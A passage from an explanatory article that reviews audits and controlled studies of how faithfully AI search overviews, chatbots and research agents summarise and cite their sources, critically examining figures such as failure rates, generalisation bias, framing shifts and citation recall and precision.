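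Some of the remaining failures come from pages that changed between the search and the check. Only 48% of claims were supported in the Climate category, which was mostly weather searches. An overview might have given the correct temperature from Google's live weather data, but the cited page had a new forecast by the time the software opened it hours or days later. School closures caused the same problem. When Climate and the identifiable live-information searches in three other categories were excluded, support ranged from 85.9% for shopping to 94.8% for health.

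The health result is encouraging, but it covers only 74 overviews. More than half of all the searches were about sport, because that is what trends on Google, so the 11% largely reflects sports searches. The rate may be different for questions about a rash or a tenancy agreement.

Repeating the audit would also mean checking different text. When the software ran the same search on two different days and got an overview both times, the wording matched exactly in only 0.06% of cases, and the set of links in 0.24%. The overall failure rate barely changed when Xu and colleagues gave every distinct search equal weight, which suggests that repeated searches don't explain it. But nobody can check the answer a particular reader saw unless someone saved it.

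### Good sources and faithful answers

Xu and colleagues found almost no relationship between the credibility of the sites an overview cited and the share of its claims that those sites supported. They scored credibility using a published index that combines several sets of ratings by experts and the public. On its scale from 0 to 1, Reuters gets 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The correlation between credibility and the share of supported claims was about 0.045, so credibility accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in that share.

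The result makes sense if most failures happen when the model writes. A model can add a ticket seller to a sentence about Coachella whether the source is a national newspaper or a fan's blog. Google therefore can't expect to eliminate unsupported claims just by choosing better pages, and it already seems to choose fairly good ones. The sites cited in overviews had an average reliability score of 0.732, compared with 0.645 for the first page of results from the same search. That gap is uncertain, because it disappeared under a different measure that estimates a site's reliability from the links between news sites.

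The index covers only 60.5% of the pages the overviews cited, so the average also leaves out many unrated sites.

### From claims to whole answers

Readers see whole answers, and a failure rate of 11% per claim adds up quickly. With about 13 claims in an overview, and if every claim failed independently of the others, the share of overviews with at least one failure would be

1 − 0.89¹³ ≈ 0.78

or 78%. Xu and colleagues found a lower figure, 58.1%. Of the 7,491 overviews that they could check, 3,141 had no failed claims and 4,350 had at least one.

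The difference probably arises mainly because failures cluster. Overviews with any failures had about 2.5 on average, but would have had about 1.85 if failures were independent. The median overview had support for 93% of its claims, while in 205 overviews fewer than half of the claims had support, and in 64 none did. Length also plays a part, since some overviews contained only a few claims and had few chances to fail, while the longest contained 64 claims.

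Most overviews contain at least one claim that fails the check, although most claims in most overviews pass it. A headline could accurately report either finding. Because unsupported claims cluster, a reader who finds one in an overview has more reason to doubt the others.

### The Oumi test and Google's reply

Oumi, an AI start-up, conducted the other large audit of AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. It entered the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test set of difficult factual questions, into Google Search. It did this in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that readers could not verify through the links reportedly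 rose from 37% to 56%.

If both figures are right, Google's answers became more accurate but harder to check. This would be an example of the gap between factual accuracy and faithfulness.

Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that the comparison of support between the two models used only the 158 questions for which Oumi could reliably obtain overviews and citations both times. In the first round, 89% of the 158 overviews were correct, with 52% correct and fully supported and 37% correct but containing at least one unsupported claim. In the second, 94% were correct, with 38% fully supported and 56% containing at least one unsupported claim. As a share of correct overviews alone, those with unsupported claims rose from about 42% to about 60%.

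The correction raises the share of overviews that fail but barely changes the size of the increase. A jump of 19 percentage points across 158 questions is too large to be chance, but it may be because Gemini 3 wrote longer answers. One unsupported claim is enough to fail an overview, so longer answers would fail more often even if each claim were as reliable as before. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the new model from that of any other changes Google made to its search system during those months.

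Oumi's larger sample of 1,609 overviews, containing 4,876 claims, gives a firmer figure for Gemini 3 but no comparison over time. Of the overviews, 39% were correct and fully supported, and another 52% were correct but had at least one unsupported claim. Of the individual claims, 67% were supported.

Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether each overview answered its question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the cited sources supported it. Oumi checked HallOumi++ by hand on only 25 accurate overviews, a small sample for such an important part of the test, and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Oumi had not released HallOumi++ when it published the results, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test with it. The company also had a commercial interest in the outcome, and Webb's account includes an offer of free credits for building similar models.

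Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". It objected, among other things, that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for and that some answers in SimpleQA's key are wrong. The company said it preferred a version with fact-checked answers and about a quarter of the questions. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3 percentage points, and questioned whether Oumi should have tested Google's product on Google's own dataset.

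Google is right that SimpleQA isn't typical. Its questions are deliberately hard, so a 9% error rate on them is weak evidence of how often an ordinary search goes wrong. The Times's estimate of total errors also appears to assume that every search produces an overview. According to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, the Times estimated tens of millions of erroneous answers an hour, based on more than five trillion searches a year. That is about 570 million searches an hour, and 9% of them is 51 million. If only 13.7% of searches produced an overview, the rate Xu and colleagues measured for trending searches, the total would still be about 7 million an hour, though trending searches aren't typical either.

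The objection about the answer key is weaker. Errors in the key would affect the accuracy scores, but presumably by a similar amount in both rounds, so they would not explain the improvement. They barely affect the finding about support, because HallOumi++ compared each claim with the cited text rather than the key. Google's complaint about the choice of questions applies to that finding, but Xu and colleagues used people's actual searches and also found unsupported claims in more than half of the overviews.

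A better objection would have been that Oumi looked at too little of each page. Many links in AI Overviews lead to a particular passage, which the browser highlights when the page opens. Oumi kept only the overviews whose links all worked this way, and judged each claim only against the highlighted passages. Suppose an overview gives a footballer's goal total and date of birth, and the link highlights the sentence with the goals. If the date of birth appears two paragraphs lower, that claim fails Oumi's test, though a reader who scrolled down would find it. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may use text outside the highlighted passages, as well as sources it doesn't show.

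### Why the figures differ

Some of the shares below, such as the 56% and the 58%, come from adding or subtracting the audits' published counts. All the shares describe answers from real products.

| Audit | What it counted | Share | Questions | Judge and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Answers with a significant sourcing issue | 31% | 30 news questions | Journalists, cited sources |
| EBU | Answers with any sourcing issue | 56% | The same | The same |
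| Xu and colleagues | Claims that failed | 11% | Trending searches | Grok 4.1, retrieved page text |
| Xu and colleagues | Overviews with at least one failed claim | 58% | The same | The same |
| Webb | Claims without support | 33% | SimpleQA | HallOumi++, highlighted passages |
| Webb | Overviews with at least one unsupported claim | 52% to 61% | The same | The same |

The last row is a range because the 52% covers only correct overviews. Incorrect overviews made up 9% of the total, and an unknown number of them also contained unsupported claims.

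If any fault counts as a failure for the whole answer, the failure rates in all three audits fall between 52% and 61%. The audits arrived at these similar rates for different reasons, so they don't confirm a single number. Xu and colleagues' overviews had about 13 claims each and a low failure rate per claim, while Oumi's had about three claims each and a per-claim failure rate three times as high. The broadcasters' 56% includes answers with no links, and it would be 47% without Gemini.

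The gap between 11% and 33% of claims is harder to explain, because both figures describe Google's overviews in early 2026. Highlighted passages contain less than whole pages, and this alone could account for much of the gap. Google may also have had fewer good pages to work from on SimpleQA's obscure questions. The two judges may also have treated inferences differently. Grok accepted claims that followed from a page without appearing in it. HallOumi++ labels inferred claims separately, but Webb doesn't explain whether they counted as supported. Running both judges on the same overviews could separate these causes, but apparently nobody has done this.

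For a single sentence in an AI Overview, the 11% is the better starting point because it comes from real searches and a fuller reading of the pages. Allowing for the unread social media pages and the limited check on Clear verdicts, a range of about 7% to 15% seems reasonable. The broadcasters' figures can't narrow this range because they cover only chatbots answering news questions. The broadcasters left out AI Overviews after finding that Google often didn't show one for current news. Formal measures of citation quality would split some of these categories further.

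### Partisan sites that look like local news

All of these audits mainly test whether a source backs a claim and reveal much less about who is behind the source. In September 2026, before the US midterm elections, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit in Politico Magazine that examined who is behind the cited sources. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard collected 168 election answers from seven chatbots and found that 81 of them (48.2%) cited at least one partisan website that resembles a local newspaper. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

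NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it benefits from showing that chatbots need them. Its figure also isn't an error rate, because a partisan site can report a candidate's voting record correctly and a chatbot can summarise that report faithfully. But the reader isn't told that a political network published the report, which most people would want to know before deciding how to vote.

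A month later, a separate investigation for NPR, the American public radio network, reported that ChatGPT was picking up sites posing as local news, while Google's products avoided promoting them (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives, and 19 of the responses, about half, cited at least one article from the same network of sites.

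One question was which candidates in Michigan's 4th congressional district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, wrote that he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon describes itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but NPR found that all 16 stories it had published were about McCann.

If the Beacon sets out McCann's plan, a summary of it would be rated Clear under Xu and colleagues' rules. The ranking is more doubtful, since a site that writes about only one candidate is a poor basis for comparing him with the others. A credibility score might not have helped, because a site like this may well be among the two-fifths of cited pages that have no rating. NPR could not find out who runs the Beacon, so ChatGPT could hardly have named its backers, but it could have mentioned that every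 story on the site was about McCann, the candidate it ranked first.

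## Controlled tests of what summarising changes

A bad sentence found in an audit of a live product may come from the model, but it may also come from a snippet that cut off a caveat or a page that has since changed. Controlled tests remove most of this doubt. A researcher gives the model a text, asks for a summary and compares the two, so any change comes from the model. These tests are less realistic than audits because they leave out the search for sources, and several use small or old models that few people would choose today.

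The table illustrates the five kinds of change using the invented drug trial, in which pain fell 18% with the drug and 11% with placebo.

| Change | What a summary of the trial might do |
|---|---|
| Broader claim | State that "the drug relieves pain", with no limit on whose pain or for how long |
| Dropped qualification | Leave out the call for a larger trial |
| Shifted tone | Call the 18% fall "impressive" |
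| Over-weighted opening | Spend most of its length on the 120 adults, who come first in the report |
| Added fact | State that patients tolerate the drug well |

The kinds overlap, since the easiest way to broaden a claim is to drop a qualification.

### Findings broader than the study

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) ran the most detailed test of broadened claims, published in Royal Society Open Science as *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They had ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek, summarise 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They varied the prompts and settings and collected 4,900 summaries.

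Two coders then labelled every original and every summary. They called a text "generalised" if its statement of results did at least one of three things:

- describe a whole category without any quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- report a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied
- recommend an action

A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them and mostly agreed.

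One of the originals reported a trial of dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. The drug "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control through 26 weeks" at both weekly doses tested, but didn't affect body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option for improving glycaemic control" in this group. This sentence omits the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with placebo, and a doctor could read it as advice to prescribe the drug.

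Among the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised by this definition. The summaries of those abstracts compare as follows.

| Text | Generalised, plain request | Generalised, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | (no request) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The request for accuracy, "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing", nearly doubled the odds of a generalised summary across the models, though the margin of error runs from an 11% increase to more than a tripling. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but acknowledge that they haven't tested the idea. They tried only one wording, so other requests for accuracy might work better. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from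 0.7 to zero cut the odds by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared chatbot summaries with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarise new articles for other experts. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, summarising the same articles, had 4.85 times the experts' odds of generalising. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely", but odds ratios overstate such differences in likelihood. For example, Llama 3.3 had 39 times the odds of the original abstracts, while the counts in the table, 89 and 20, differ by a factor of about four and a half. The human comparison left out Claude, whose summaries stayed closest to the abstracts, and the chatbots might have compared better with human writers from university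 press offices.

The change that makes a summary count as generalised is often minor. For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee also published counts for each type of change. Under every prompt, the number of summaries that became generalised exactly equals the number that switched from past to present tense, so the label seems to have depended on verb tense. In one of their examples, a DeepSeek summary states that bariatric surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers where the abstract had "was associated". Many editors would accept that change, but it counts as much as the dulaglutide sentence.

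Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a press release about the study, refers to "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% figure is for Llama 3.3 with the accuracy prompt, and the study didn't assess whether the broader conclusions were false. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that whether a generalisation counts as a mistake depends on what people think summaries are for. Peters told Live Science that generalising can look harmless "until you realize it's changed the meaning of the original research". Both points seem right, and the study's coding can't separate harmless generalisations from those that change the meaning.

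With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the claims in 48 of the medical abstracts and narrowed them in 3. Random errors alone would probably have been more evenly split.

### Changes of tone and emphasis

A summary can also keep the scope of a text but change how favourable it sounds. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured this by having six models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a framing shift whenever the two labels differed.

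The average was 26.42%. It combines about 22% for reviews with about 30% for interviews, according to results for the individual models in an earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), and in the replies to the paper's peer reviewers.

The earlier version also breaks the shifts down by direction for four of the models. In reviews, the most common shift was from positive to neutral. Only about 4% of review summaries went from neutral or negative to positive. For GPT-3.5, favourable shifts (7.9%) were almost as common as unfavourable ones (8.1%). These figures don't support the description in ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* that the models tend to lean positive.

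Some of the shifts may be labelling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it made independent mistakes at that rate on each review and its summary, the labels would differ in about 15% of pairs even if no summary had changed the tone. Three of the six models had shift rates of 14.5% to 16% for reviews. A review and its summary resemble each other, so the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Labelling errors therefore probably affect fewer than 15% of pairs, but they could still account for a sizeable share of the measured shifts.

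The published example shows how subtle the judgment can be. A customer likes a Samsung tablet's apps and custom home pages, complains about its 8 GB of storage, still enjoys it "most of the time", and then says they are returning it. GPT-3.5's summary mentions the customisation and the apps, lists the faults and ends with the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary lost some of the review's warmth, but a person asked for three sentences might have written something similar.

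To measure position bias, the over-weighting of a text's opening, Alessa and colleagues divided each source into thirds. They converted the summary and each third into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated how similar the summary was to each third. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. By this measure, 10.12% of summaries were biased.

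That is hard to treat as an error rate, because many reviewers put their verdict in the first sentence and a good summary would resemble that sentence. The measure also gave an odd result when Alessa and colleagues made Llama 3 8B summarise each third separately and gave the parts almost equal space. The bias score rose from 7.0% to 15.1%, when it should have fallen.

The academic who oversaw the peer review raised a related objection. Alessa and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that all parts of an interview are equally valid, and the academic replied that summarising would then be pointless. Another reviewer noted that the study lacked a comparison with human summaries, which Peters and Chin-Yee included in theirs.

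Alessa and colleagues tested 18 remedies, and none worked in every case. Making negative words less likely cut Llama 3 8B's framing shifts in reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%, but raised its position bias from 7.0% to 18.4%. Telling the same model to be an unbiased summariser lowered its framing shifts for interviews and raised them for reviews, in both cases by less than one percentage point.

### What shoppers did with the altered summaries

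Alessa and colleagues tested whether such changes affect people's decisions in a study of 70 people. According to ScienceBlog, they recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and had them choose between two manufacturers of products such as kettles and video doorbells. Participants read either original reviews or AI summaries. They chose to buy in 84% of cases after a summary and 52% after an original review, and would pay 4.5% more for the same product after a summary.

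Alessa and colleagues told their reviewers that they used only cases in which a model had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive, so the summaries were not typical. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes the selected examples as extreme, but it opens by saying that customers are 32% more likely to buy after reading a chatbot's summary, without limiting the claim to such examples. The 32% should also be 32 percentage points, the gap between 84% and 52%, which makes customers about 1.6 times as likely to buy.

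The test does show that people respond to a false change of tone. About 4% of review summaries from the four models with published breakdowns had such a change. If each of these summaries raised purchases by 32 points and all other summaries had no effect, the average increase across all reviews would be about 1.3 points. Summaries that made good reviews sound worse might cancel out even this increase.

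A group that read faithful summaries would have made the result clearer. People may be more likely to buy a kettle after reading a short, tidy text than a rambling review, whatever its tone, and comparing altered summaries with full reviews can't separate that effect from the effect of a change in tone.

### Where the 60% comes from

The paper's most quoted figure comes from a separate test that didn't involve summaries. Alessa and colleagues asked three small models whether descriptions of news events were true, without giving them any article to consult. Half of the descriptions were real, and the other half were negated versions of the same events. Some of the events happened after the models' training ended.

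The published abstract reports that models "hallucinate on 60.33% of post-knowledge-cutoff questions". That figure matches the average error rate on the real descriptions alone, where Llama 3 8B wrongly rejected 25% of the recent true events, Llama 3.2 3B rejected 65% and Phi-3 mini rejected 91%. Phi-3 mini called nearly everything false, so it scored 98% on the negated versions. On news from before the cutoff, the three models still rejected an average of about 55% of the true events. The test therefore mostly shows that very small models are bad at checking news from memory, and it measures fabrication only loosely.

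Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly reported that AI "hallucinated 60% of the time when queried about the products". The questions were about news. UC San Diego's press release may have contributed to the mistake, because it gives the 60% figure for "user questions" just after discussing reviews and only afterwards explains what the questions were about. Readers of the article could easily conclude that most AI review summaries contain inventions, which the study never tested.

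### Summaries of summaries

When a paper is turned into a press release and then a news story, each writer works from the previous version. AI can add more steps to this chain with little effort, and a few studies have tested what happens to the content along the way.

*Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) provides a useful human baseline. Participants summarised research papers, and others then summarised those summaries. Compared with control summaries, the chains did the most damage to a study's outcomes and conclusion. Less important details, such as how long the study lasted, were better preserved and often became more prominent.

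*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested language models mainly by having them translate English texts repeatedly and comparing each new English version with the first. Distortion built up along the chain. A lower temperature and stricter prompts reduced it but didn't stop it. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues passed texts from one model to the next. They warn that biases too small to notice in one output can grow over many, until the texts settle into a stable form, which they call an attractor.

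Peters and Chin-Yee's counts show how this could work for broad claims. With the plain request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 of the 80 restricted medical abstracts (17.5%) and narrowed 3 of the 20 generalised ones, keeping 85% as they were. Suppose it treated its own summaries in the same way. If g is the generalised share before a round of summarising, the share afterwards is

0.85g + 0.175(1 − g)

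Starting from 20%, the calculated share rises to 31%, then 38%, then 43%, and eventually levels off at about 54%. Claude's tendency was too weak to be statistically significant after one round, yet over many rounds it would more than double the share. By the same calculation, ChatGPT-4o would reach 65% after one round and level off at 80%. Nobody has run this experiment, and 3 cases out of 20 are too few to estimate a rate reliably, so only the general pattern deserves any confidence.

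When a summary is itself summarised, broadened claims accumulate because these errors mostly go one way. Shifts in tone go both ways and should partly cancel. A dropped qualification stays lost because the next model's input doesn't include it. If each round kept a given caveat 90% of the time, only 59% of caveats would survive five rounds. A fact added in the first summary becomes part of the source for the second, so even a perfectly faithful model will repeat it.

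### Fewer inventions, but still omissions

Newer models invent much less. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had models answer questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers with no hallucinations or distortions, though the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. In the 2020 experiments, most single-sentence summaries contained unfaithful content. The tasks differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

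The smaller GPT-5 Nano made seven such errors. It misread specialised methods, and this affected its judgment of how strong a paper's evidence was.

Omissions followed a different pattern, with Gemini 2.5 Pro having the most and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest. The models also tended to leave out the same information, so asking a second model may not reveal what the first one missed.

It is less clear whether the other distortions have shrunk. No one seems to have published a repeat of Peters and Chin-Yee's test with the leading models of 2026, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro already have successors. On tone, the newest models in Alessa and colleagues' study did worst with interviews, at 46% for Qwen3 and 42% for Gemma 3, though both are much smaller than the models behind the main chatbots.

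### How supported sentences can mislead

Checks of citation support can't detect omissions, as the invented trial showed, and a lenient checker may also pass a broadened claim.

The customer who reviewed the tablet was returning it, but a summary could still report that they found it a "fun, useful tablet for the price" that "can be super fast" and is "very light and attractive". Even a strict checker would approve all three phrases, because they are the customer's own words.

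Adding the return would fix most of the problem, but the summary could still mislead through emphasis. It could give the praise four sentences and mention the return in a final clause, and each claim would still pass.

To catch these faults, a checker would have to start from the source and decide what any fair summary must include. That is easy for the tablet, but two careful editors would probably make different lists for an hour-long interview.

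## What citation scores measure and miss

To score an answer's citations, a rater or a program takes each statement in the finished answer, opens the pages cited for it and decides whether they support it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two scores that researchers still use. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statement.

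Recall and precision are each easy to raise alone. Liu and colleagues note that an answer that cited every page on the internet after every statement would have high recall, but few of its citations would be relevant. An answer with one correctly cited statement and ten uncited ones would have perfect precision but a recall of 9%.

### One answer, several scores

Suppose an AI intermediary answers a question about the invented drug trial with four sentences and five citations.

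| Sentence | Page cited | What the page backs |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 120 adults. | Trial report | All of it |
| | Manufacturer's home page | Nothing |
| Pain fell 18% with the drug, and a larger trial starts in May. | Trial report | The first half |
| | Register of trials | The second half |
| It is well tolerated and related to ibuprofen. | Drug database | Only the relation to ibuprofen |
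| It works within an hour. | None | |

Two of the four sentences pass, so citation recall is 50%. The trial report supports the first sentence, and two pages together support the second. The whole third sentence fails because its remark on tolerability is unsupported, and the fourth fails because it has no citation.

Three of the five citations count, so citation precision is 60%. Liu and colleagues count a citation to a page that supports only part of a sentence if the pages cited for that sentence together support all of it and no single page does. Both pages cited for the sentence about pain meet this condition. The drug database doesn't, because half of the sentence that cites it has no support anywhere. Liu and colleagues also combine the two scores into one, called F1, which here is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 55%.

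Other scorers treat partial support differently. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark that counts any citation giving full or partial support, and the judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accepts a page that backs some of a statement's key points. The drug database passes under either rule, so four of the five citations count (80%). A scorer that tested each page alone against the whole sentence would accept only the trial report cited after the first sentence (20%). A precision figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the scorer's rule for partial support.

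### From human raters to automatic scores

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) describes the test behind these scores, part of a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement passes if an ordinary reader would accept it with "According to [source]" in front. The framework deliberately ignores whether the source is right, so it measures faithfulness to the source and not accuracy. Raters also have to read each statement in context. They can't check "He was 25 years old" alone, but in a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, it means that Harrison was 25 when the album came out.

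In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines and had 34 people use this test to judge whether the citations supported the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence, a measure called precision. Raters tended to find the engines with higher precision less useful, possibly because those engines copied more text from their sources. Four engines are too few to establish a pattern, but an engine can easily score well by copying.

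Human rating is slow, so Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, replaced it with a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Their benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions. On the 1,000 from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, about half of the sentences that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote with ordinary prompts lacked full citation support. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that nine studies had reused ALCE, more than had reused any other benchmark of its kind.

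### Research agents

Many recent results concern research agents, which run a series of searches and write a long report with links. *ReportBench* (2025) found that 79% of the cited statements in reports by OpenAI's Deep Research matched their sources, compared with 73% for Google's equivalent.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the consultancy PwC, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of cases in which the page supported the claim ranged, among these models, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicks a link and sees a relevant headline has therefore learned little about whether the page supports the claim.

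When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models had too much information to combine accurately. The scoring may have exaggerated the fall, because it tested each page separately against the whole sentence, the strict rule that gave 20% in the drug example. Reports that draw on more pages probably contain more sentences that rely on two pages together, and those sentences would fail even if the two pages together fully supported them.

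*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tests answers to unsolved biomedical questions. Of the answers' 4,649 citations to papers that exist, 37% fully supported the claim, 47% partly supported it and 16% pointed to the wrong paper. Citation precision is therefore 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support does too.

A low recall score can have very different causes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems in which several models pass notes to one another before one of them assembles the report. They traced each failed sentence back to the step where the error began. Some errors were hallucinations, meaning the text went beyond the material the model had received. In others, the content was sound but the citation was missing, incomplete or lost along the way.

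| System | Citation recall | Errors that were hallucinations | Rough share of all sentences hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

The last column is the share of failed sentences times the share of errors that were hallucinations, which assumes about one error per failed sentence. On that assumption, MS-Agent added less unsupported content than AI-Q, even though its recall was half as high. Among other faults, MS-Agent cited the ID numbers of its own internal notes instead of web pages. Readers can't check those sentences, so the low score is fair, but it doesn't mean MS-Agent made more up. The sample of 20 research tasks is too small to rank the two systems confidently.

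Models that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 15% of sampled outputs. In AI-Q, 62% of sampled summaries that combined all the documents from a search contained mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues then told AI-Q's final writer not to use information without a citation, and recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on a larger set of 50 tasks. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain the gain.

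### Whether the model used the page

Citation scores measure whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the model got the claim from that page. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) sets out this distinction, using "corroborative" for the first and "contributive" for the second.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites a retrieved page containing that sentence. The model may have taken the fact from the page, or it may have produced the answer from its training and cited the page because it matched. The output is the same in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the page both supports the statement and affected it, which is a narrower definition than one requiring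 only that a summary agree with its source.

Some systems are designed to write an answer first and attach links afterwards. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT answered from memory and a program then added the best-matching passage to each sentence. Citation recall was 27%, compared with 74% when ChatGPT had the passages while writing. Many of the answers from memory were correct but didn't closely match any passage.

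A model that writes citations as it generates text can also cite a passage that did not influence its answer. For example, it may write "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is" because training has made that word very likely. It then predicts whether a citation marker or a full stop comes next. A passage that mentions Germany makes the marker more likely, even if the passage had no effect on the word "Berlin".

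van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found evidence of such a process inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They asked it questions such as the capital of Uganda, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped parts of the model's internal state between the two runs. Whether it cited the document depended heavily on a match between the name "Uganda" in the document and in the question. The internal state at the answer itself, "Kampala", mattered less than they had expected. Strengthening the components involved by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed the answers. This suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes, at least in one small model answering single-fact questions.

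For a reader who opens the cited page, it may hardly matter whether the model took the claim from it. If the trial report gives the 18%, it is good evidence for that figure wherever the model got it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, go too far when they write that a page lacks "confirmatory power" if it didn't produce the claim. The greater danger is that a system looking for a page to match an answer it already has may pass over pages that contradict it, so the reader sees only the match. A model that relies on memory may also repeat last year's figure after the page has changed.

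### Planting, removing and changing text

Researchers can test causation by altering the retrieved pages and asking the question again. Wallat and colleagues did this with Command R+, which Cohere trained to give cited answers. They collected short phrases for which the model had cited a page, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added each phrase to a different page, without any context that would support a claim, and repeated the question.

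The model cited the altered page for the phrase in 12% of cases when the page was random, 57% when the model had judged the page relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when it had cited the page for something else. Wallat and colleagues take this as evidence that the model answers first and finds a citation by matching words.

The experiment is better evidence that models cite by matching words than that they answer first and add citations afterwards. A model could read "Emperor penguin" on the altered page, use it in the answer and cite the page without relying on its memory. A relevant page about penguins may also have supported part of the answer before anyone altered it. The abstract's "up to 57% of the citations" therefore shouldn't be read as the share of ordinary citations that models add afterwards. Wallat and colleagues call the test preliminary.

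*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removed text instead. The model should be less likely to write a claim when the sentence that led to it is removed. As an example with made-up figures, suppose a trial report and a news story both give the 18% fall in pain, neither mentions side effects, and the model has the following chances of writing each claim.

| Pages given to the model | "Pain fell 18%" | "It is well tolerated" |
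|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 80% |
| Trial report only | 89% | 80% |
| News story only | 88% | 79% |
| Neither | 3% | 78% |

The remark on tolerability stays in the summary no matter which pages are removed, so it probably came from the model's training. The pain figure depends on the pages, but removing them one at a time wouldn't show this, because the number appears on both.

ContextCite deals with such overlaps by removing many random combinations of sentences. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits a simple linear model that gives every sentence a score. In the made-up case, with whole pages in place of sentences, the average log-odds of the pain claim are 2.14 with the trial report and −0.74 without it, so the report scores about 2.9. The news story scores about 2.8. For the tolerability claim, both pages score less than 0.1. In a real example about Antarctic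 weather, 32 random removals were enough to identify which two of 98 sentences were mainly responsible for an answer.

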